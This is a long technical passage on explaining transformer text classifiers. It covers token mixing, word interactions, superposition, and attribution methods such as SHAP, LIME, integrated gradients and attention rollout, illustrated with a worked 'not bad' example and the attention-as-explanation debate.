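If sensitivity were split equally among 58 tokens, each would account for 1.7%. Even after the last layer, a token typically accounts for about six times that share at its own position, but nearly nine tenths of the sensitivity there is to other tokens, especially the nearest neighbours. These figures describe sensitivity to tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of deleting a whole word.

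*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) found similar evidence in GPT-2 Medium, a decoder, using a different measurement. It split the model's internal vectors into a part that comes from the token itself and a part that comes from context. The token part stayed about 3.1 long across layers, while the contextual part grew from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The two parts also pointed in partly opposite directions, which the paper takes as a sign that context overwrites the token.

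Yet the input token can still be recovered from the hidden vectors. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the hidden vectors back to the input embeddings, then picked the nearest token in the same text. At the last layer this found the right token 93% of the time, though it had only about 58 candidates to choose from. Without the trained map, the hidden vectors stay close to their own input embeddings up to about layer 4, and then the success rate falls steadily. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) similarly concludes that from about layer 8 the vectors can no longer be interpreted in terms of the embeddings. A map trained on layer 1 recovers fewer than 70% of the tokens in layers 11 and 12, which shows that how the network stores the token also changes with depth.

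Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts lead a decoder to different final vectors at the last position, so no information about the text is lost. Exceptions require weights that random initialization and ordinary training have zero probability of producing. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two texts had the same vector, and an algorithm reconstructed the exact input from the hidden vectors of a single layer.

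So the network preserves the text, but in a form that people can't read without a way to decode it. Even if a word is still present in the final vector, the classifier's output layer may not use it. For example, a sentiment classifier may carry a restaurant's name through to the last layer and give it no weight there.

Mixing also makes attention weights harder to interpret. A large weight from "great" to "not" connects two words in layer 1, but in layer 8 it connects two mixtures of many words. Brunner and colleagues also prove that the weights are not unique in long texts. Each head in BERT-base averages value vectors of length 64. Once a text has more than about 64 tokens, some of those vectors are combinations of others, so infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same average and exactly the same prediction. Mersha and Kalita (2026) point out in *Explainable AI* that the weights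 also leave out much of the calculation, including the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

### Interactions between words

Suppose a classifier gives "great" a logit of +2, "awful" −2, "not great" −1.5 and "not awful" +0.5. These values are sensible, but no set of fixed word weights can add up to them. "Not" would need a weight of −3.5 to get from "great" to "not great", but +2.5 to get from "awful" to "not awful". The effect of "not" depends on the word it negates, and a list with one number per word cannot represent that.

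A transformer can make any group of tokens interact, so separate features for pairs like "not great" would not be enough to describe it. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups.

Some interactions between words come from language itself, as with negation, but attention also creates interactions between unrelated words. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect". In an additive model, each token contributes its own fixed amount to the logit, so every additional "perfect" changes the logit by that amount. In a transformer, an attention head outputs an average, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are, so the prediction stays the same however often the word is repeated. A transformer therefore cannot be an additive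 model, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. The proof covers any number of layers.

This argument leaves out position vectors, which would let a real network tell texts of different lengths apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still could not learn to undo the averaging, and they tested this on unmodified models. They generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, so that the true rule was additive, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. On texts that repeated "perfect", the transformers gave almost constant outputs, while simple fully connected networks followed the additive rule well. They also gave a BERT classifier two passages of film reviews, first separately and then joined. In a linear model, the log odds of the joined text would be the sum of the log odds of the two passages, but in BERT they were not.

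The proof rules out a list of word weights that holds for every text. But it relies on texts that repeat one word, which are unusual, so it does not show how far from additive a classifier is on ordinary reviews. Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two numbers, a value and an importance, and averaging the values with weights that depend on the importances. This captures the averaging but not the negation in the example above. For "not" and "great" to average −1.5, the value of "not" would have to be below −1.5, but for "not" and "awful" to average +0.5, it would have to be above 0.5.

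Interactions also limit what readers can infer from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) examines SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most common attribution methods. It shows that, for any class of models that is at least mildly rich, seeing such an attribution does not guarantee better-than-random predictions of how the model would behave on a changed input, unless one makes strong extra assumptions about the training or the data.

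### Neurons that do not match concepts

Neurons might be better units than words for describing what happens inside a transformer. A neuron is one entry of a vector inside the network. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) counts 768 in the output of each BERT-base layer. If one neuron had a high value for complaints about food and another for praise of the staff, people could interpret a prediction from those values.

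Some neurons have a clear meaning. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) examined 128 neurons of an image classifier by hand and found that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that at least some of the concepts they responded to had no apparent connection. In large language models, neurons with a clear meaning seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). For text classification, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 5% of GPT-2's neurons that mattered most for each class and found that some neurons were selected for every class. Knowing that one of these neurons is active is of little help in predicting the text's label.

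A neuron can also seem to encode a single concept when it doesn't. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a 2021 study in which single BERT neurons seemed to encode one concept on one dataset and something entirely unrelated on another, which the researchers called an interpretability illusion. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), they also found coherent patterns for random directions in the vector space about as often as for real neurons. A list of texts that strongly activate a neuron is therefore weak evidence of what the neuron does.

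The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in very small networks, including one that had to store five features in two dimensions. Two neurons can represent five concepts as directions in a plane, spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel. If a text contains one concept, the network's vector is the tip of that concept's spoke. The dot product of the vector with each spoke is then 1 for the concept in the text, 0.31 for the two neighbouring concepts and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero leaves a positive value only for the concept in the text. However, each neuron's value depends on at least four of the five concepts.

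The trick fails when concepts occur together. If a text contains two concepts whose spokes are not neighbours, the dot product is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the concept whose spoke lies between them. The procedure then recovers only that third concept, which is absent from the text. Superposition therefore works best when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts. This is plausible for language, since any one text mentions only a few of the possible concepts.

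*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) concludes from the toy networks that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations. It is less certain whether superposition is the main reason for polysemantic neurons in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes that explanation as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every concept. For example, two concepts may be represented by directions at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there is one neuron for each. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

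A single neuron is a poor unit of explanation under either rotation or superposition, but the remedy differs. After a rotation, 768 neurons still represent at most 768 concepts, and researchers only have to find the right axes. Under superposition, there may be many times more concept directions than neurons, so researchers need methods that look for them, such as sparse autoencoders.

Even the right directions may not have names. A concept, as Barez and colleagues define it, is a distinct, reusable unit of information, and people may have no word for it. The newswire's house style in Verma's fake-news data may be a mild example of such a concept.

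### Large linear models, tree ensembles and the Rashomon effect

One can object that this problem is not unique to transformers, because simpler models are also unreadable once they are large enough. Examples include the linear classifier with 50,000 weights and boosted tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Molnar notes that boosted tree ensembles are not normally considered interpretable at all.

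The objection is right that transformers are not the only models with too many numbers to follow, and that replacing a transformer with a large ensemble may gain little. But each weight in a linear text classifier belongs to a word, and BERT has no such weights. Tree ensembles fall in between, because each split in a tree tests a named feature but the splits interact. Molnar points out that if every tree is limited to one split, the ensemble becomes something like a sum of separate effects, one per feature. Such an ensemble can still have hundreds of trees, but it is easier to read because the features don't interact.

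Another objection is that there may be no single correct explanation, because several models can predict about equally well for different reasons. The existence of such models is called the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 Japanese film that tells four incompatible versions of a murder. Verma's linear classifiers are close to an example, because they scored almost as well without the "Reuters" tag as with it. Someone explaining the model trained with the tag would name the news agency, while someone explaining the other would name features of style, and they could both be correct.

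That conclusion holds only for explanations of the data. A researcher who wants to know what distinguishes fake news from genuine news cannot read it off one accurate model, because another accurate model might distinguish them differently. Molnar raises the effect for this purpose, and in connection with models that are interpretable by design. But a hospital that uses one particular classifier wants to know why that classifier assigned a code. That question has an answer, even if it is hard to find, and the answer does not depend on what some other model would have relied on.

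### Exact linear equivalents of a single prediction

The most technical objection is that a transformer's prediction can be rewritten as a linear calculation after all. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for six families of open-weight LLMs, including Llama 3.3 70B. The method runs the model on one text and records the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function. It then treats all of these as constants. What remains is a sum with one matrix $J_i$ for each input embedding $x_i$:

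$$y = \sum_i J_i(x)\, x_i$$

The result $y$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. At full numerical precision, it differs from the model's own output by about one part in a million.

Swish, a function used inside some of these models, shows how this is possible. It multiplies a number by its sigmoid, $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.88, so $f(2)$ is $0.88 \times 2$, the same value as a linear function with slope 0.88. At $x = -2$ that linear function gives −1.76, but Swish gives −0.24 because the sigmoid has changed to 0.12. A linear form that is exact at one input can therefore be wrong at another. Golden states that the same applies to the whole model. The matrices differ for every text, and each one depends on all the tokens in the text, including those it does not multiply.

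This is compatible with Leemann and colleagues' proof that no fixed token weights work for all texts, because Golden calculates new matrices for each text. Exactness alone means little, since many matrices can turn any one input into the right output. Golden's matrices are more informative than an arbitrary choice because they follow the model's own calculation.

These explanations are long, however. In Llama 3.2 3B each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so the matrix for a single token has about 9.4 million. Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix, and that some of these correspond to recognizable words. For the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge", "Golden" and "most", though those from the early layers were unintelligible. *DePass* (2025) condenses the result further by splitting the hidden vectors into one part per input token. Each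 token ends up with a single number, and these numbers add up exactly to the model's logit.

For a single prediction, a sum over tokens can reproduce the output of a model with billions of parameters, so scale is not an insurmountable obstacle. But the linear form doesn't explain why its constants have the values they do. In "not great", the attention weights determine how much "not" affects the vector at "great", and Golden's method records those weights without explaining them. Deleting "not" changes the weights, and therefore the matrix for "great", so finding out what "great" would have contributed on its own requires running the model again.

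## Explaining one prediction by its words

Running the classifier again on an altered text is the basis of several well-known attribution methods. Others use gradients or attention weights from inside the model. All of them produce one number per token, but they define a token's contribution differently, and the numbers can differ even for a phrase of two words. Suppose an invented sentiment classifier gives these probabilities of a positive label:

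| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (neither word) | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 |

Each word lowers the probability on its own, but the two together raise it.

### Leaving words out

The simplest method deletes one word at a time. If $f(x)$ is the probability for the full text and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, the attribution is

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

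Deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, and deleting "bad" lowers it to 0.4. So "not" gets a score of 0.7, "bad" gets 0.4, and both count as evidence for a positive label. These scores add up to 1.1, although the probability for the whole phrase is only 0.3 higher than for the empty text.

A text of 20 words needs 21 runs, and anyone can check a number by repeating the deletion. The results are misleading when words duplicate each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either alone is enough for a probability of 0.95, deleting one changes nothing, so both get zero. Deletion also creates texts that nobody would write. Hardly any review consists only of the word "not", so the 0.4 reflects how the classifier treats an input unlike its training data. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) calls this a fundamental challenge for all methods that mask or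 replace words.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words. The method starts with an empty text, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the probability. It repeats this for every other order of adding them, then averages the changes for each word.

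With "not bad" there are two orders. If "not" arrives first, it changes the probability by −0.1, and "bad" then changes it by +0.4. If "bad" arrives first, it changes the probability by −0.4, and "not" then changes it by +0.7. The averages are 0.3 for "not" and 0.0 for "bad". For a text with a set $N$ of $d$ words, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

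where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ arrive before word $i$.

So "bad" contributes 0.4 by one method and 0.0 by the other, and both numbers are correct. The 0.4 is how much the prediction would change if the writer had omitted "bad". The phrase scores 0.3 higher than the empty text, and the 0.0 is the word's share of that difference.

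The gap comes from the interaction between the words. Separately they contribute −0.1 and −0.4, which would lower the probability from 0.5 to zero. It is actually 0.8, so the interaction adds 0.8. Deleting either word removes the whole interaction, so leaving words out credits the full 0.8 to both. Shapley values split it evenly, adding 0.4 to each word. A Shapley value of zero, like the second word's (−0.4 + 0.4), therefore doesn't mean that the classifier ignored the word.

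SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine-learning predictions. Computing them exactly requires running the model on every subset of the words, more than a million runs for a 20-word text, so in practice the software estimates them. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear regression, weighting the subsets so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

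### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It fits a small linear model that imitates the classifier on texts similar to the one in question. The software deletes random words to create altered texts, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to those that are closer to the original. If $z_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is present in an altered text $z$ and 0 when it is absent, LIME looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimize

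$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

Here $\pi(z)$ is the weight for closeness, and $\Omega(w)$ is a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. The coefficients are the attributions.

For "not bad", LIME has only four texts to fit. Without the penalty and with equal weights, it gives 0.3 to "not" and 0.0 to "bad", the same as the Shapley values. If each missing word halves a text's weight, the scores are 0.43 and 0.13. As the weights favour the full phrase more, the scores approach 0.7 and 0.4, the numbers from leaving words out. The explanation therefore depends partly on how the user defines "similar".

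One can also check LIME's fidelity, or how closely its linear model reproduces the classifier. With equal weights, the linear model gives "not bad" a probability of 0.6 instead of the classifier's 0.8. With halved weights, it gives 0.71. No linear model can match all four probabilities, because "not" and "bad" interact.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the full text shows how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 to average gradients along a straight path instead, from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

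$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In a transformer, $x_i$ is one entry of a token's embedding, and a common baseline sets all entries to zero. Mersha and Kalita replace the integral with an average over evenly spaced steps, then sum the results over a token's entries to get one number per token. As with Shapley values, these numbers add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for the baseline, a property called completeness.

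To apply this to "not bad", let $s$ and $t$ be the strengths of "not" and "bad", each between 0 and 1. The simplest function that matches the four probabilities is $f = 0.5 - 0.1s - 0.4t + 0.8st$. At the full phrase, its gradient is 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". At the start of the path, the gradients are −0.1 and −0.4. Their averages along the path are 0.3 for "not" and 0.0 for "bad".

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
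|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one word out | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gradient at the full phrase | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| LIME, halved weights | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The results match this closely only because the example is so simple. Inputs between the four points are diluted embeddings that correspond to no text, and a real network can behave in any way there. Integrated gradients therefore usually differ from Shapley values.

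All of these methods also depend on what it means for a word to be absent. One can delete the word, replace it with a fixed neutral token, or replace it with words from other texts. If "good" replaces "bad" and the classifier gives "not good" a probability of 0.15, then "bad" is worth 0.65 instead of 0.4. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish between averaging over replacements drawn without regard to the remaining words and averaging over only those that occur together with the remaining words. The two methods agree in general only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report their choices along with the results.

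### Attention weights and attention rollout

Attention weights need no extra runs, because the model already computes them to make its prediction. The simplest attribution for BERT takes the last layer's attention weights from the special marker, whose vector goes to the output layer, and averages them over the 12 heads. Heads and layers can be combined in many other ways. In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) tried different combinations and chose, for each prediction, the one that scored best on a measure of faithfulness.

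Because vectors in later layers are mixtures of many words, the last layer's weights don't refer to single words. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace them back to the input. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads. Every layer also adds its input to its output, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$, in which each position draws only on itself, and then multiplies the layers together:

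$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A^{(l)} + I\bigr), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

The marker's row of $R$ contains one share per input token. For example, a text might have two positions, each of which puts a weight of 0.4 on the other in both of two layers. Mixing in the identity halves this weight to 0.2. After two layers, the other position's share is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$.

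Raw attention weights and rollout scores are never negative, so they can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. In a standard BERT classifier they are also the same for every label, because the network computes them before the output layer, though some multi-label classifiers have separate attention weights for each label. As Mersha and Kalita noted, they also leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

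### The dispute over attention as explanation

The three 2019 papers that framed this dispute all tested mainly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a vector forward from each word to the next. In the simplest of these classifiers, a single attention layer then gives each word's vector a weight, and the output layer receives the weighted average. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, directly before the output, whereas BERT-base has 144 attention heads in 12 layers.

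Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by the effect of leaving the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and leaving words out. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was close to 0.1 for both. A simpler model that processed each word without its context reached about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspected that the first model's recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention layer, so the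 weight on one word partly reflects other words.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights lead to different predictions by changing only those weights in a trained network. Shuffling them at random often made little difference, even when one word had received a large weight. The paper also searched, separately for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the probability of a positive label at 0.01. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words seem to be near-certain signs of the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

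In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently gave attention an easier test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted label changed. In their main models, which applied attention first to words and then to sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the label, although most texts had about ten sentences or fewer.

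Serrano and Smith then removed inputs one after another until the label changed. If attention ranks inputs well, few removals should be enough. In every model that mixed context into the words, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight found a smaller set more often than ranking by the weights themselves. Without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

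Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to their changes to the weights. The network learned its attention weights together with everything else, so weights inserted afterwards don't belong to any trained model. Searching for new weights separately for each text also leaves too much freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so it is not surprising that many sets of 179 weights lead to the same single number. More fundamentally, they argued that attention offers "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another one does not refute it.

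"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention can be used as an explanation. One replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrained the network to see whether it needed attention.

| Dataset | τ of attention and gradients, recurrent network | Same, model without context | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
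| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.938 | 0.899 |

The correlations come from Jain and Wallace, and are given as a range where the two classes differ. The F1 scores come from Wiegreffe and Pinter. Attention hardly improved the classifier on the two news datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that results from such datasets cannot be evidence against attention as an explanation. Their argument excludes the newsgroup posts, which had by far the lowest correlations.

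Another test trained the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. On SST it varied surprisingly little. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, so the large changes Jain and Wallace achieved there are less impressive. A third test gave the network's attention weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes data, this model reached an F1 of 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The network's weights therefore contain information about word importance that is useful outside the network.

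Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter succeeded in training complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. On IMDB, one such network kept an F1 of 0.906 although its attention differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible distance on average. But when the simple model used attention weights from a more strongly altered network, its F1 on IMDB fell from 0.905 to 0.700. The altered weights worked as well as the originals only on the anemia data.

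Both sides found that a network can often reach the same predictions with quite different attention weights, but they drew different conclusions because they had different standards. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to show why the model made its prediction, and the alternatives are a serious problem for that purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the alternatives are a problem for anyone who wants one true account of the model, but not for someone who wants a plausible rationale.

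### Attention in transformers

Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head self-attention might behave differently. In one respect the problem is worse there, because Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same prediction in long texts, so no search is needed to show that alternatives exist in BERT. However, researchers have found transformer heads that specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports an argument from 2020 that this makes attention suitable for global explanation. But a head that reliably links verbs to objects does little to explain why one review counted as negative. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then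 have to test by switching off parts of the network.

Newer methods mostly combine attention with other signals. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compared its method with eleven others on BERT and four sentiment datasets, deleting the most important tokens first and measuring how far the probability fell. Neither raw attention nor rollout ranked in the top three. Two methods that did, AttCAT and Contrast-CAT, multiply attention weights by gradients and by the token's internal vectors, so attention seems to help when combined with other signals. Contrast-CAT's first place is weaker evidence because the method discards candidate explanations that do badly on a similar deletion test.

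Mihaila trained a small network to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a label, using only 24 attention weights per token from BERT's last layer. On a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, it reached an F1 of 0.473 against the human markings, while the best of 13 existing methods scored 0.396. For this test, the network was trained on words that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had marked for two other tasks, whereas the other methods had no such training. The result shows that attention weights contain information about which words people find relevant, but it doesn't show whether BERT relied on those words.

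*Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more basic objection from Bastings and Filippova, who ask why the faithfulness of attention matters when methods designed to measure importance already exist. Those methods disagree with each other, so the objection does not settle the matter.

### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top features, ordered them differently, or gave them different signs.

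Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}(E_a, k) \cap \text{top}(E_b, k)|}{k}$$

*Rank agreement* counts only features that both methods rank in the same position. If one method ranks the words "awful, service, pizza" and another "service, awful, pizza", feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 1/3.

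For text, Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, to a recurrent classifier of AG News topics. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement, the share of these words that two methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs. Feature agreement, the share that both methods picked regardless of position, reached 0.61 for two closely related gradient methods. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual. Rank agreement is a strict measure, since one extra word near the top moves every later word out of position. But the correlations between complete rankings were modest too, 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to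 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

These figures weaken one argument against attention. On AG News, Jain and Wallace found correlations of about 0.4 between attention and gradients in a similar network, using a different coefficient that tends to give lower values. Attention therefore disagreed with gradients no more than some methods designed to explain predictions disagree with each other. In Jain and Wallace's own data, however, gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

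The size of the units also matters. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of the picture. Attributing a prediction to phrases or sentences might similarly reduce disagreement for text, though Krishna and colleagues did not test this.

When practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make practitioners' work easier, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Disagreement isn't always a sign of error either, since 0.0 and 0.4 were both right for "bad". Someone who knows what they want to find out can often choose between the methods on that basis.

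### What one can infer from an attribution

A user who sees only the Shapley values for a text cannot tell whether deleting a word would change the prediction. In the classifier above, the Shapley values for "not bad" are 0.3 for "not" and 0.0 for "bad", but deleting "bad" changes the prediction by 0.4. A second invented classifier gives 0.5 to the empty text, 0.8 to "not", 0.5 to "bad" and 0.8 to "not bad". Its prediction for "not bad" and its Shapley values are the same as the first classifier's, but deleting "bad" has no effect.

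*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. For any two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it, the proof constructs one model that fits each. Both models have identical attributions, so a user can't decide between the hypotheses from the attributions. The proof does this by changing the models' outputs at inputs far from the one being explained, which changes the average against which the attribution is measured but not the behaviour nearby.

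Any rule for deciding on the basis of the attribution has a sensitivity (how reliably it detects the behaviour when it is there) and a specificity (how reliably it rules it out when it is not). In the worst case over all models in the class,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does equally well. The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, so it applies to neural networks but not to linear models. It covers continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

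Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images, none of them text. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images when the features were single pixels. To answer a question about a specific change, they recommend making the change and rerunning the model as many times as necessary; for the user's question, deleting "bad" and rerunning it once is enough.

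Another way to handle interactions is to score groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. If "not bad" is treated as one unit, it gets a score of 0.3, and there is no interaction to divide between the two words. Someone still has to choose the groups, and in a longer text there are many candidates.

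Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, blame the complexity of the models more than the explanation methods. They represent everything the user already knows as a set of possible models. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative by this definition.

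Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't constrain the function elsewhere. They become informative if the gradient's size and rate of change are limited. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited. Günther and colleagues prove that unlimited depth makes SHAP uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. A user can therefore have the correct contributions for one input and learn nothing about the predictions for others.

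They prove this for tabular data, and the SHAP result may not carry over to text because it relies on two random inputs almost never sharing an exact value. This is true of precise measurements but not of reviews that contain the same words. The proposed remedy applies more widely. An attribution is more useful if it comes with a guarantee about the model, such as a limit on how abruptly its output can change.

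### Attribution for large language models

Molnar argues in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that these methods still work for language models, because an LLM is a classifier that predicts the next token. Its labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 200,000 for GPT-5. In Molnar's example, the most likely token after the eight-token question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is "No", with a log probability of −1.02, or about 36%. One can pick "No" as the label to explain, switch parts of the question on and off, and compute a Shapley value for each input token. The setup is especially simple for text classification if the prompt asks for a one-token answer such as "positive".

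Molnar explains the log probability rather than the probability, and this choice can change the result. In probability, adding "bad" first lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, and adding it after "not" raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8, so the two changes cancel. On the log scale, the drop is 1.61 and the rise is only 0.69. The Shapley values for "not bad" are then 0.93 for "not" and −0.46 for "bad", so "bad" counts against a positive label.

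The main obstacle is cost, because computing Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred model calls for each output token. At the prices in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, 200 calls cost between 4 and 54 cents with a prompted LLM and less than one cent with a fine-tuned encoder. That is affordable for one disputed decision but not for every document in an archive. Open models are cheaper to run and give access to gradients, which allow faster approximations.

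Longer answers take more computation to explain because each output token is a separate prediction. With eight input tokens, a six-token answer requires 48 attributions. One has to explain the output tokens in order, adding each to the prompt before explaining the next. A classifier avoids this if it outputs a single label without first writing out its reasoning.

If a commercial model returns no log probabilities, one can compute Shapley values only from whether the answer stays the same. The explanation is then especially poor for any label other than the one the model chose.

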